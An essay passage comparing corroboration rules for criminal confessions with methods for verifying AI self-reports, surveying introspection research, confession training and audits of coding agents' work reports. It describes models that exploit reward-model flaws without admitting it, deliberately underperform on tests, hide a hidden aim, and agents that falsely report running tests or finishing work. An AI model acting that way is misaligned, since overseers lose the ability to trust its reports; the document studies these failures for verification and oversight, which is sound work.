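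Another group is closer to the first kind of statement in the table. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory tested what the police had seized, and the tests found no illegal substance. Some of them may have believed they were carrying drugs. A judge who asked whether they were sincere, or whether they had described the place and time correctly, would have found nothing wrong with their admissions. Only a test of the substance could show there had been no crime.

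Patience Frazier's case involved a no-crime conviction and a false confession. Prosecutors in Nevada accused her of taking drugs to induce an abortion, and she pleaded guilty to manslaughter. A judge vacated her conviction in 2021, after an expert testified that nobody could say whether there had been signs of life after the birth. Another expert said there was no evidence that anything Frazier did had caused a stillbirth. Her case remained open until April 2025, when a judge dismissed it.

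Exoneration figures also cannot show whether confessions are more or less reliable than other evidence. In a 2005 article in Arizona Attorney, the state bar's magazine, the prosecutor B. Don Taylor III argued that confessions are not inherently less reliable, noting that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 61 of the first 70 DNA exonerations in the United States and false confessions to only 15. But these numbers depend on how often prosecutors use each kind of evidence. If they relied on eyewitnesses four times as often as on confessions in such cases, the two error rates would be about the same.

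### True confessions that juries never hear

Nobody keeps a registry of true confessions that courts refused to consider, and published decisions are a poor substitute. Taylor found that the Arizona Supreme Court first reversed a conviction under the corpus delicti rule in 1958. Between that decision and the 2004 case he was writing about, Arizona courts referred to the rule in more than 40 opinions but used it only once to reverse a conviction and once to uphold an order suppressing a defendant's statements.

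Taylor argued that most of the rule's effects never reach an appeal court. Prosecutors don't file charges that they expect the rule to defeat. They drop others when a witness fails to appear, or lose them when the trial judge excludes the confession or acquits the defendant before the jury can decide. His everyday example is a single-car crash after which someone admits to the police that he was driving. If nobody saw the crash, there may be no other evidence of who was driving. Taylor thought that such admissions are almost always true. That is plausible, although the person may be covering for someone else in the car, and Taylor gave no figures.

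Even with a complete list of excluded confessions, no one could tell from the list which were true. *State v. Nieves*, the case that prompted Taylor's article, illustrates this better than he intended. Michelle Nieves died at home in Phoenix in March 2001, at almost ten months old. The doctor who performed the autopsy found no sign of suffocation and told the police that it was "probably a SIDS death" (sudden infant death syndrome). Two weeks after the funeral, her mother, Maria de Lourdes Nieves, told her pastor that she had covered the baby's nose and mouth with her hand after a fight with her husband. She repeated this to the police on video. When the doctor learned of the confession, he said he could not rule out smothering.

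At the trial, the defence presented evidence that the baby, Michelle, had repeatedly lost consciousness a few days before she died. A doctor testified that Nieves was psychotic and untreated when she confessed. Nieves told the jurors that she had found Michelle with her nose and mouth covered. The jurors also heard experts from both sides on false confessions, and convicted Nieves of murder. An appeal court reversed the conviction in 2004 because the confession was the only evidence of a crime.

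Taylor presents this as a guilty woman escaping justice. He may be right, because she confessed to someone she trusted before any officer questioned her about it, and she gave a motive. But grief and psychosis can also lead a mother to blame herself for a natural death, and the autopsy fitted both explanations. The evidence Taylor describes does not settle whether the court's decision was a correct rejection or a false one, so her statement could belong in either the first or the fourth row of the table.

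Differences in effort partly explain the contrast with wrongful convictions. Lawyers may spend decades looking for proof that a prisoner is innocent, and a DNA test sometimes provides it. Few people have a reason to keep checking whether a confession is true after a judge has excluded it, and in the United States the rule against double jeopardy usually prevents a second trial after an acquittal. Some excluded confessions truthfully describe acts that did leave evidence, but no witness was willing or able to present it in court. In Alvin Plastow's case, the South Dakota Supreme Court noted that the girl had described the abuse to a trained interviewer, but neither she nor the interviewer was going to testify.

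The effect of the exclusion is also hard to determine. Prosecutors might have convicted some of these people with other evidence if they had looked for it, and jurors might have acquitted others even after hearing the confession. The model's 434 missed claims are therefore not a count of guilty people who would otherwise have gone to prison.

### Whether people discount doubtful statements

The case for letting a jury hear a poorly corroborated confession is stronger if jurors can recognise its faults. In *LaRosa*, the Colorado Supreme Court doubted that they can, citing judges who feared that jurors would rush to believe a confession without seriously considering whether it was false. These were judges' impressions, and the court said it did not want to enter an "empirical battle" over how often false confessions occur.

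In 2005 Taylor had taken the opposite view, arguing that courts trust juries every day to weigh testimony from criminals, drunkards and children. A defendant can also call an expert to explain why people confess falsely, as Nieves did. Taylor acknowledged that researchers disagreed about jurors. Some argued that a confession overwhelms all other evidence, while a 1984 review concluded that juries are on balance more critical of confessions than judges are.

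In an experiment published in 1997, Saul Kassin and Holly Sukel tested whether people can set aside a confession they distrust. Mock jurors read one of several versions of a murder trial. In one version, the defendant confessed as soon as the police questioned him. In another, he confessed after a detective waved a gun at him, and a third contained no confession. Those who read about the gun said that the confession was involuntary and had not influenced them. They still convicted more often than those whose version had no confession, even when the judge had told them to disregard the confession.

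The result casts doubt on relying on jurors to correct a judge's mistake, because these jurors had noticed the problem and thought they had dealt with it. Judges may do no better. In an experiment Brian Wallace and Kassin published in 2012, a confession obtained under heavy pressure also made experienced judges more likely to find a defendant guilty.

Neither experiment directly tests the standards compared here. The participants read summaries rather than sitting through a trial, and the jurors in the 1997 study did not deliberate. The researchers also varied how the police obtained the confession, not which of its details other evidence confirmed. Jurors who cannot ignore a coerced confession might still notice that nobody has confirmed the part about the lighter, but a judge should not assume that they will, especially when a prosecutor tells them how many other details are correct.

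Intelligence services have tried to prevent a similar error by making analysts judge the source and the information separately. In a system NATO countries use, often called the Admiralty code, an analyst rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if there is no basis for judging, and rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth cannot be judged. An unreliable source who reports something that others have confirmed should get E1. A source with an excellent record who reports something improbable should get A5.

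Analysts seldom use such combinations. Researchers working for the U.S. Army examined ratings from field exercises in the 1960s and found that the letter and number usually matched, so information from a B source tended to get a 2. In a study published in 1975, Michael Samet asked Army officers to estimate how likely reports with different ratings were to be true. Many did not treat the two scales as independent, and they gave more weight to the information's rating than to the source's.

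Reliable sources tend to supply accurate information, so matching grades are not always a mistake. But an analyst may give a report a 2 only because it comes from a B source, and a colleague may then read the B and the 2 as two reasons to believe it. Suppose the odds that the report is true start out even, and the source's record raises them to four to one. Someone who counts that record twice will put the odds at sixteen to one.

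The two scales suit Justice White's example of the narcotics in the locked safe. An informant with a perfect record deserves an A, but his report should not get a good number until someone learns how he knows. The Army's experience suggests that printing two boxes on a form is not enough to make people judge the source and the information separately. It would probably help to have one person rate the source and another rate the information without seeing the first rating.

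### How much an error costs

The best row in the count depends on how bad each error is. If accepting a false claim does harm *a* and rejecting a true one does harm *r*, it makes sense to accept a claim only when its probability is greater than *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*). This threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we treat his ratio as a measure of harm, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

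In the model, a critical claim is about 69% likely to be true when four incidental details check out, and about 96% likely when it has direct support. Only direct support meets Blackstone's threshold. If accepting a false claim is more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a true one, the police would do better to reject every statement than to accept those with four correct details. If the two errors are equally bad, the tests perform about equally well: checking four details produces 424 errors in total, and requiring direct support produces 442.

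The same statement can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. A detective who looks under a drain cover loses a few minutes if the speaker is lying and may find the lighter if the speaker is telling the truth. That search is worth making even if the statement fails the four-detail test, since about 55% of such statements are right about the critical detail. A mistaken arrest does more harm than a wasted search, and a mistaken conviction does far more.

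The harm also depends on which kind of false statement the court has accepted. If the man from Mill Road confesses to a fire that the wiring caused, one innocent man goes to prison. If someone else set the fire, an arsonist also stays free. In the second case, the false confession harms both the aim of protecting the innocent and the aim of catching the guilty, so the usual picture of a trade-off between them is misleading.

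Defenders of a low threshold for admitting confessions reply that prosecutors must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt after a confession is admitted, and that the trial can expose whatever the judge missed. They think it is better to admit a doubtful confession, since later evidence can correct the mistake, than to exclude a true one for good. The military rule follows this logic by letting court-martial members weigh a confession that had only slight corroboration.

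The reply is sound if new evidence emerges at trial, but often there is no trial. Frazier pleaded guilty, and so did David Vasquez, whom detectives had prompted about the Venetian blind cords. The police may also stop investigating once they have a confession, as they did in Jeffrey Deskovic's case, which leaves little new evidence to emerge at trial.

Review by a judge after the prosecution has presented its case does not screen out unreliable confessions either. In *LaRosa*, prosecutors suggested dropping the corroboration requirement and asking only whether a reasonable juror could convict. The Colorado judges answered that any confession would pass that test, however unreliable, because a confession is by definition an admission of guilt and the test requires judges to view it in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

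If every case did go to trial, though, and the jurors applied the standard of proof perfectly, in the model they would receive 514 statements with four correct details and know that about three in ten were wrong about the critical claim. Without further evidence, they would have to acquit all 514 defendants. If they convicted only when there was also direct support for the critical claim, they would accept about 106 of the 355 true claims and 3 of the 159 false ones. Proof beyond reasonable doubt can therefore exclude nearly all the errors that a lenient rule admits, but in this model only because the jurors require direct support and the judge did not.

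## Accepting AI self-reports on their overall reliability

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, will answer questions about what it can do, why it gave an answer, how it would behave in a new situation and whether it feels anything. Its developers can check some of these answers, such as a claim that it can search the web, but often not the ones that matter most. For example, if a company is deciding whether to let a model read its email, and the model says it would never leak a message, no set of tests covers every situation in which it might.

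The police had the same difficulty with the man from Mill Road, and under the overall-trustworthiness standard the company could handle it the same way. It could ask the model many questions about itself that the company can already answer. If the model does well, the company could give some credence to its other answers.

### Questions with known answers

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) develops this idea for an especially hard case, getting evidence about whether AI systems have conscious experiences, desires or pain, which might make it matter morally how people treat them. Researchers who study these states in humans mostly ask people about them. But Perez and Long thought existing models' answers were no evidence of their internal states, because of how developers train the models. They first train a model to predict the next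 word in an enormous amount of human writing (pretraining), then train it on example dialogues and people's ratings of its answers (post-training). A model might write "I am in pain" only because people often write that, or deny being in pain only because raters liked such denials.

Perez and Long's remedy was to train a model further on questions about itself that developers can already answer, such as how accurate it is on a topic, whether it wrote a given passage, or which part of a prompt most influenced its reply. Developers would leave some categories of question out of the training and test the model on those. If a model trained to describe its uncertainty could also describe what had influenced its answers, it would have learned more than a list of correct replies. Perez and Long hoped that this ability would extend to questions about pain and desire, for which nobody knows the correct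 answers.

They also proposed a control in which developers train a second copy of the model on similar questions about the world, such as how well people do on a maths exam instead of how well the model does. If the copy trained on questions about itself is more likely than the second copy to report having desires, the difference may come from what it learned about its own states. This comparison can show that training in self-description changed the answer, but not that the new answer is true.

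Perez and Long said they were "not confident" that the approach would work. Habits from earlier training might survive, and the new training might alter the states it was supposed to reveal. The held-out categories also still have known answers, so testing a model on them does not test it on questions that nobody can check. There is reason to expect its reliability to differ between the two, because developers have stronger motives to shape what a model says about its feelings than what it says about its maths scores.

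### Tests of the proposal

Perez and Long later wrote *Looking Inward* (2024) with Felix Binder and others to test whether a model can learn anything about itself that an outsider could not. The researchers trained each model to predict its own behaviour and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. This suggests that models have what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour.

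A model could predict its own response by working it out silently and then describing it, without knowing why it responds that way. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore asked models about the reasons for their choices. They showed two OpenAI models the choices of 100 imaginary agents, each choosing between items of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Each agent gave five attributes, such as ceiling height, random weights that never appeared in the examples. The models learned to choose in the same way. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

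The weights the two models reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually governed their choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Without this training, the same models had correlations of 0.10 and about zero. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became more accurate in reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

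Random weights make this a clean test because the models could not have guessed them from common sense or read them anywhere. But every question was about how a model weighs attributes in making a choice, so a good score is a much stronger reason to believe the model about an untested choice than about leaking email.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of questions. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained a small add-on that makes a version describe its own habit. The add-on also worked, but only partly, on versions with quite different habits. One model had learned 52 habits that all served a single hidden aim. With the add-on, it reported 16 of them but never the aim, so its self-reports were right about many of the incidental details but omitted the critical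 one.

The add-on was worse at bringing out habits that the original model had before the researchers made their versions of it. It brought out two such habits in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the same habits later. This matters to a company that buys a finished model, because the habits it needs to know about are already in the model. False alarms were also common. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses, but models with other faults did so in 16%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about two, which is enough to justify a closer look at a model but not much more.

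### Training models to confess

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to follow their main answer with a separate confession of what they did wrong. They rewarded honest confessions separately from task performance, so a model did not have to give up one reward to earn the other. This is like promising a suspect that nothing he admits will affect his sentence. On average, the trained models left few of their failures unconfessed.

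A low average is good evidence about the training method, but its value as evidence about a single report depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a model reports 5% of its failures as successes and never reports a success as a failure. If it fails at 100 of 1,000 easy tasks, it reports 900 real successes and 5 false ones, so about 0.6% of its reported successes are false. If it fails at 900 of 1,000 hard tasks, it reports 100 real successes and 45 false ones, so about 31% are false, even though it misreports the same share of its failures.

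The average can also obscure differences between kinds of failure. Suppose that 90 of the 100 failures on easy tasks are slips and the other ten are forbidden shortcuts. If the model confesses to every slip, all five concealed failures are shortcuts, so it hides half of the shortcuts it takes and is a selective speaker. Testers can also count only the failures they detect by some means other than the model's confession. If they miss a failure and the model doesn't confess to it, they will record a success.

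Some evidence suggests that training a model to admit one kind of fault makes it more willing to admit others. Dietz and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Li and others trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives, which are a much more serious matter. But the researchers needed to know about those objectives to score the admissions, so even this result concerns questions with known answers.

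A model's track record also applies only to that model, not to others trained the same way. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the same training 20 times on a small model that already tended to admit failure. The task was to combine four numbers to reach a target, and the researchers rewarded only correct solutions. The finished models were similarly good at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. In another experiment, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, made that share vary between 19% and 85%.

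Nobody rewarded these models for admitting failure, so this was not a test of confession training. Another result suggests that an explicit reward might help. When the researchers taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when, the phrase appeared in between none and 90% of responses after further training. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A reward for confessing may make that behaviour similarly stable, but a developer who retrains a model should measure its honesty again rather than rely on the old figure.

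### Accurate answers without self-knowledge

A model can also answer questions about itself correctly because it resembles other models and knows what they are like. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the largest test of this possibility. It used nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules while working independently. Of the twelve model entries, from six companies, six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without a setting that makes the model reason before it answers.

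Each evaluation measured how often a model did something under various conditions. In one, the tester pushed back against a model's correct answers to exam questions. The conditions were the exam subjects, and the rate was how often the model gave in. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rates, and calculated how closely the predictions matched its behaviour across conditions. They also asked other models the same questions, and asked each model about AI agents in general.

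| Who answered | About whom | Information supplied | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model | Itself | Its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside model | The model | The same record | +0.28 |
| The model | Itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model | Capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
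| Other models | Themselves | The exact test items | +0.35 |

When models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless. Seeing the exact items helped, but their predictions were just as accurate when the question was about AI agents in general (the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error). Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. The best predictor was how other models had behaved, which had a correlation of +0.53 and didn't require asking any model for a prediction.

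These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing individual to know about itself. Models did behave nearly alike on tests of ability. But on two evaluations of models that deal with customers under a company's rules, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the models still predicted their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar did find a small sign of individual knowledge, in that predictions based on the exact items added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed, mostly in two of the nine evaluations. They point out that a model could have done this by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

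Models consistently made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves, and they predicted higher rates for themselves when a high rate was creditable, as on tests of ability. A model's denial that it would do something harmful is therefore weak reassurance. An admission runs against this bias and probably deserves more weight, for much the same reason that courts take statements against the speaker's interest more seriously.

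Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The gains also did not transfer broadly, since a model that had learned to state its rates for whole conditions did not become better at predicting from the exact items. Plunkett and colleagues' more encouraging result was about new choices of the same general kind, so the two findings are compatible.

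One reason for caution is that a model may recognise a public evaluation and behave unusually well. Another is that the largest models often behaved too uniformly on the complex tasks for anyone to score their predictions. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they described themselves no more accurately than smaller models did, though the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest advantage.

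For the company with the email, a high score on known questions may show only that the model can describe a typical AI assistant. Suppose the model behaves like a typical assistant on 90 of 100 test questions and differently on the other ten. If it merely describes a typical assistant, it will score 90% but be wrong about itself on all ten. It will also deny leaking email, even if it has that fault and other assistants don't.

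A model with self-knowledge and one with only general knowledge about assistants would both answer the 90 ordinary questions correctly, so those answers don't help distinguish the two (their likelihood ratio is one). Similarly, any passer-by could have described the plaid shirt in *Florida v. J.L.* Only the ten questions on which this model differs from others can show self-knowledge. A tester should therefore choose such questions and compare the model's answers with those of other models.

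### Training as contamination

A model can learn an answer about itself from its training, much as a suspect can learn a detail from the officer who questions him. The philosopher Kristina Šekrst traced one such answer, the denial of consciousness, to the text the model learned it from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) begins with two conditions that a statement must meet to count as testimony about the system that produces it. The word "I" must refer to that system (the reference condition), and the state that the statement describes must help produce the statement (the causation condition). A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition, because today's weather has no effect on the recorded words.

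Šekrst studied two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training text and intermediate versions. Garrett had to infer how most of the details in false confessions reached the suspects, but Šekrst could count how often a phrase appeared in the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of Pythia's pretraining data. It occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example dialogues that OLMo 2's developers used next.

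The models' behaviour changed at the same stage. The probability that OLMo 2 would follow "As an AI language model, I don't have" with the word "feelings" rose from about 0.001 before it was trained on the dialogues to about 0.25 afterwards. The next stage, training on people's preferences between answers, halved the rate at which the model claimed to be conscious when asked directly.

The finished model's answers changed with the prompt. It answered no in 23 of 25 trials when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 trials, with walks by a river and jogs in the park.

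Šekrst argues that training makes a model's denial of feelings as unreliable as its claim to have them, though people usually raise the problem only about the claim. If a model did have some inner state, she reasons, the people who chose its example dialogues and rated its answers could not have observed that state. They would have trained the model in the same way, and it would deny the state just as often. The denial is therefore equally likely whether it is true or false, like the missing memories in *Guihama*, and a developer who quotes it to reassure the public is only repeating the training data.

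On her account, a report counts as evidence only if it stays the same when someone rephrases the question and its "I" refers to the system each time. Also, either training must not have made the answer the model's default at any stage, or researchers must be able to show that the answer changes when they alter an internal state they identified by other means. Human reports of pain qualify in the second way. People learn the word "pain" from others, but what they say still varies with the injury.

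That comparison also shows that even a complete history of a phrase does not prove that no inner state affects its use. Šekrst accepts this and says that the causation condition is "not met", which is a weaker claim than saying that researchers have refuted it. Her models were also small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the leading commercial systems are far larger and trained differently. She says her data cannot settle anything about those systems. An outsider could not repeat her count on them without their training text.

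Her argument is strongest where developers have deliberately taught an answer. Nobody has a comparable reason to teach a model how heavily it weighs ceiling height, so contamination is a smaller worry for such a report. The tracing may also help Perez and Long's project. They suggested removing text about consciousness from pretraining data, which would be a huge task and might leave a model unable to discuss the subject. If the standard denial comes mainly from OLMo 2's 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogue rather than its four trillion tokens of pretraining, developers could remove it with much less work, though they would still have to deal with everything people have written about their own feelings.

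### What models may know that outsiders do not

What looks like self-knowledge in a model can turn out not to be. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Later researchers found that the model was relying on surface cues that anyone could have used.

The results from the honest reviewer that Dietz and colleagues built are harder to explain away. They started with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in the system that scored its answers, and never to admit it. One invented flaw was that the system gave higher scores to answers that mention a country's population. Dietz and colleagues then trained a second persona, which switches on after the model has answered and reviews what it wrote. This persona correctly identified 96.6% of the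 answers that exploited a flaw and 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary version of the model, which had never learned about the flaws, correctly identified 46.1% of the exploiting answers and 98.3% of the clean ones.

The difference matters most when a review finds nothing wrong. A clean answer was about 28 times as likely as a bad one to get an all-clear from the trained reviewer, but only 1.8 times as likely with the outside model. Some of this advantage may come from practice, because the researchers had not trained the outside model to review. But the trained reviewer's written reviews often identified the particular flaw that the model was exploiting, even though the researchers had left those flaws out of the reviewer's training. The reviewer was drawing on something the model had learned earlier, which the outside model lacked.

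The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models made by his employer, Anthropic. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added that pattern while a model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. Šekrst accepts this as a genuine but narrow and unreliable example of a report that depends on an internal state.

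Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this is overstated. They could not test Lindsey's models, but they gave four openly available ones a similar task and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported injections in these trials too, which suggests they detected something unusual but could not tell where it came from. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to classify their own internal states, and found that simple programs given only the input performed just as well.

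Other recent work is divided. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), changing a model's internal states changed its reports even though its input text stayed the same. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected into their internal states without being able to identify it. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access "mixed".

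These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model responds to a single prompt, whatever produces the response is present inside it at that moment, so it could be trained to report on it. How often the model would give in to pressure across hundreds of situations is not present at any one moment. If they are right, a model could report accurately on what it has just done but poorly on what it is like in general. Its accuracy on the first kind of question would then be no reason to trust its promise about the email.

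Even a successful report may deserve only partial trust. In one of Lindsey's trials, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters. The model reported noticing an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It added that the thought was "overly intense" and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected the pattern and identified it correctly, but he warned that it may have made up the rest.

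## Checking AI self-reports claim by claim

Lindsey accepted only the parts of that report that his measurements supported. A developer who applies the detail-by-detail standard to AI self-reports has to do the same for every important claim, and the evidence she needs depends on what the claim is about. A model that handles a company's email could make four kinds of claim about itself:

- It could describe an action, such as deleting duplicate messages. The mail server's log and the mailbox can confirm this.
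- It could describe a disposition, for example that it would never leak a message. Developers can test this by repeatedly giving it opportunities to leak one.
- It could give a reason, for example that it marked an email as fraud because of a misspelt address. Developers can correct the spelling and see whether the model still marks the email.
- It could describe an internal state, such as unease about a request. Only measurements inside the network bear on this directly, and researchers must first establish what they are measuring.

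### An agent that changed nothing else

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files) to repair a program that fails some of its automatic tests. The agent reports, "I ran the tests, fixed the two faults and changed nothing else." That sentence contains four claims, because each of the two fixes needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Record that bears on it | How the claim could still be false |
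|---|---|---|
| It ran the tests | The log of commands and their output | It ran them before its last edit, or ran only some of them |
| It fixed the first fault | The edited code, and a test that failed before the edit and passes after it | The test does not reproduce the conditions in which the fault appears |
| It fixed the second fault | The same evidence for that fault | The agent edited a similar file that the program does not use |
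| It changed nothing else | A comparison, before and after, of everything the agent could have changed | The agent changed something that nobody compared |

A complete log can show whether the agent ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, describe an agent that reported all tests passed, although its log contained only searches through the test files. The order of events matters too, because a test run before the last edit does not show that the finished program works. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) therefore counts a check as verification only if the agent makes it once the finished work exists. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run.

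The edited files can show that the agent changed the relevant code, but not that the change worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that they would now exist. But the routine skipped every instruction because each began with a comment, so the user got the same errors as before.

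The claim that the agent changed nothing else is the hardest to confirm. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that one authenticated exception contradicts a claim about all of an agent's actions, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every action. That evidence must include a record that the agent does not write itself. Here, the developer would have to rule out a change everywhere the agent could have made one.

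Searching the log is not enough to confirm an agent's claim that it changed "nothing else". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat a claim like "I did not modify the config" as supported if no log entry touches that file. This is reasonable when the agent names a file, but "nothing else" names none, and a program that the agent runs can alter files that its command doesn't mention. The system in *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) keeps a better record. Before and after every command, it computes a hash of the files in the agent's workspace, which is a short fingerprint that changes when a file does. It stores the hashes where the agent cannot edit them and compares them with what the agent declared it was about to do. Because the system checks after each command, it can also reveal a file that the agent changed and later restored.

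That record covers only the workspace. Bobadilla and colleagues confined the agent's commands to it and cut off their network access so that they could have no lasting effects elsewhere. An agent with internet access might have sent a message or altered a remote database without changing the hashes. Limiting what the agent can do before it starts is often the most practical way to support a claim that it did not do something.

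Zhao and colleagues also distinguish the integrity of a log from its completeness. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the log records every event. If required records are missing and the others contain no exception, they call the claim undecidable. Missing records can also make it harder to disprove a false claim to have done something, because the absence of a test command contradicts "I ran the tests" only if the log is complete.

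The developer must also decide what "else" means. Running tests can create temporary files, and installing a package normally creates a file that lists versions. If those count as changes, the agent's claim will often be false for trivial reasons. Zhao and colleagues recommend fixing three things before looking at any evidence: the scope of the claim, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding. Otherwise the developer could decide what counts as a change after seeing what the agent did.

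### How often agents' reports match their records

Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports with the records of the conversations and commands that came before them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning that the records contradicted it or that it went beyond what they established. Sixty-two reports contained one such claim and 100 contained more. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

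The error rates that Yang and colleagues give for their automated checker imply that about 20% of the claims they could decide were unfaithful. Reports averaged nearly six decidable claims each. If the unfaithful claims had been scattered at random, roughly 70% of reports would have contained at least one. The actual share was lower, so unfaithful claims seem to cluster, though part of the gap may arise because some reports are much longer than others. This supports a modest version of the overall-trustworthiness standard, in which finding one claim unfaithful is a reason to doubt the rest of the report.

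Some kinds of claim go wrong more often than others. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent overstated what its work had achieved in 69% of them, and misdescribed something it had done or observed in only 13%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. An agent can thus be right about its edits and tests but wrong about whether it finished the job. These percentages cover only errors that users noticed, so they exclude any miscount that nobody caught.

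The results in *AgentSWE* suggest that reports admitting partial completion or failure deserve more trust than reports claiming completion. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they fit the courts' view that people seldom make damaging statements about themselves unless the statements are true.

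Outright pretence seems to be less common than overstatement. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small programming tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut. Most of the 14 agent set-ups did not, in any of 12 attempts, both take the shortcut and report the job as done. This is compatible with the 37% figure, which covers many kinds of error in much longer work.

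A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions, also from SWE-chat, and found that final reports referred to only about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report four claims, so most of the omissions were unavoidable. Still, a developer who confirms every claim in a report has checked very little of what the agent did. When agents departed from their plans, which is when a developer most needs an accurate report, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

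### Dispositions and repeated tests

No log can confirm a model's disposition, because a disposition concerns situations that have not happened yet. Developers can only put the model in many situations and compare what it does with what it said it would do. If it passes up a thousand opportunities to leak a message, it probably leaks rarely in situations like those, but the tests can't establish that it never leaks, which is another negative claim.

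The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how researchers dealt with this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to the model's awareness of being evaluated, and suppressed that pattern to see how the model behaved without it.

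Preferences are easier to test, since a model can make many choices quickly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had a model learn to choose for imaginary characters with random hidden weights, as in an earlier study by Plunkett and colleagues. They inferred the model's actual weights from 16 choices per character and compared them with the average of 24 reports.

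Early in training, the model already chose well. The weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A developer who watched only the choices would have seen a small improvement and could not have known that the model's reports had gone from nearly useless to fairly accurate.

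### Changing the supposed reason

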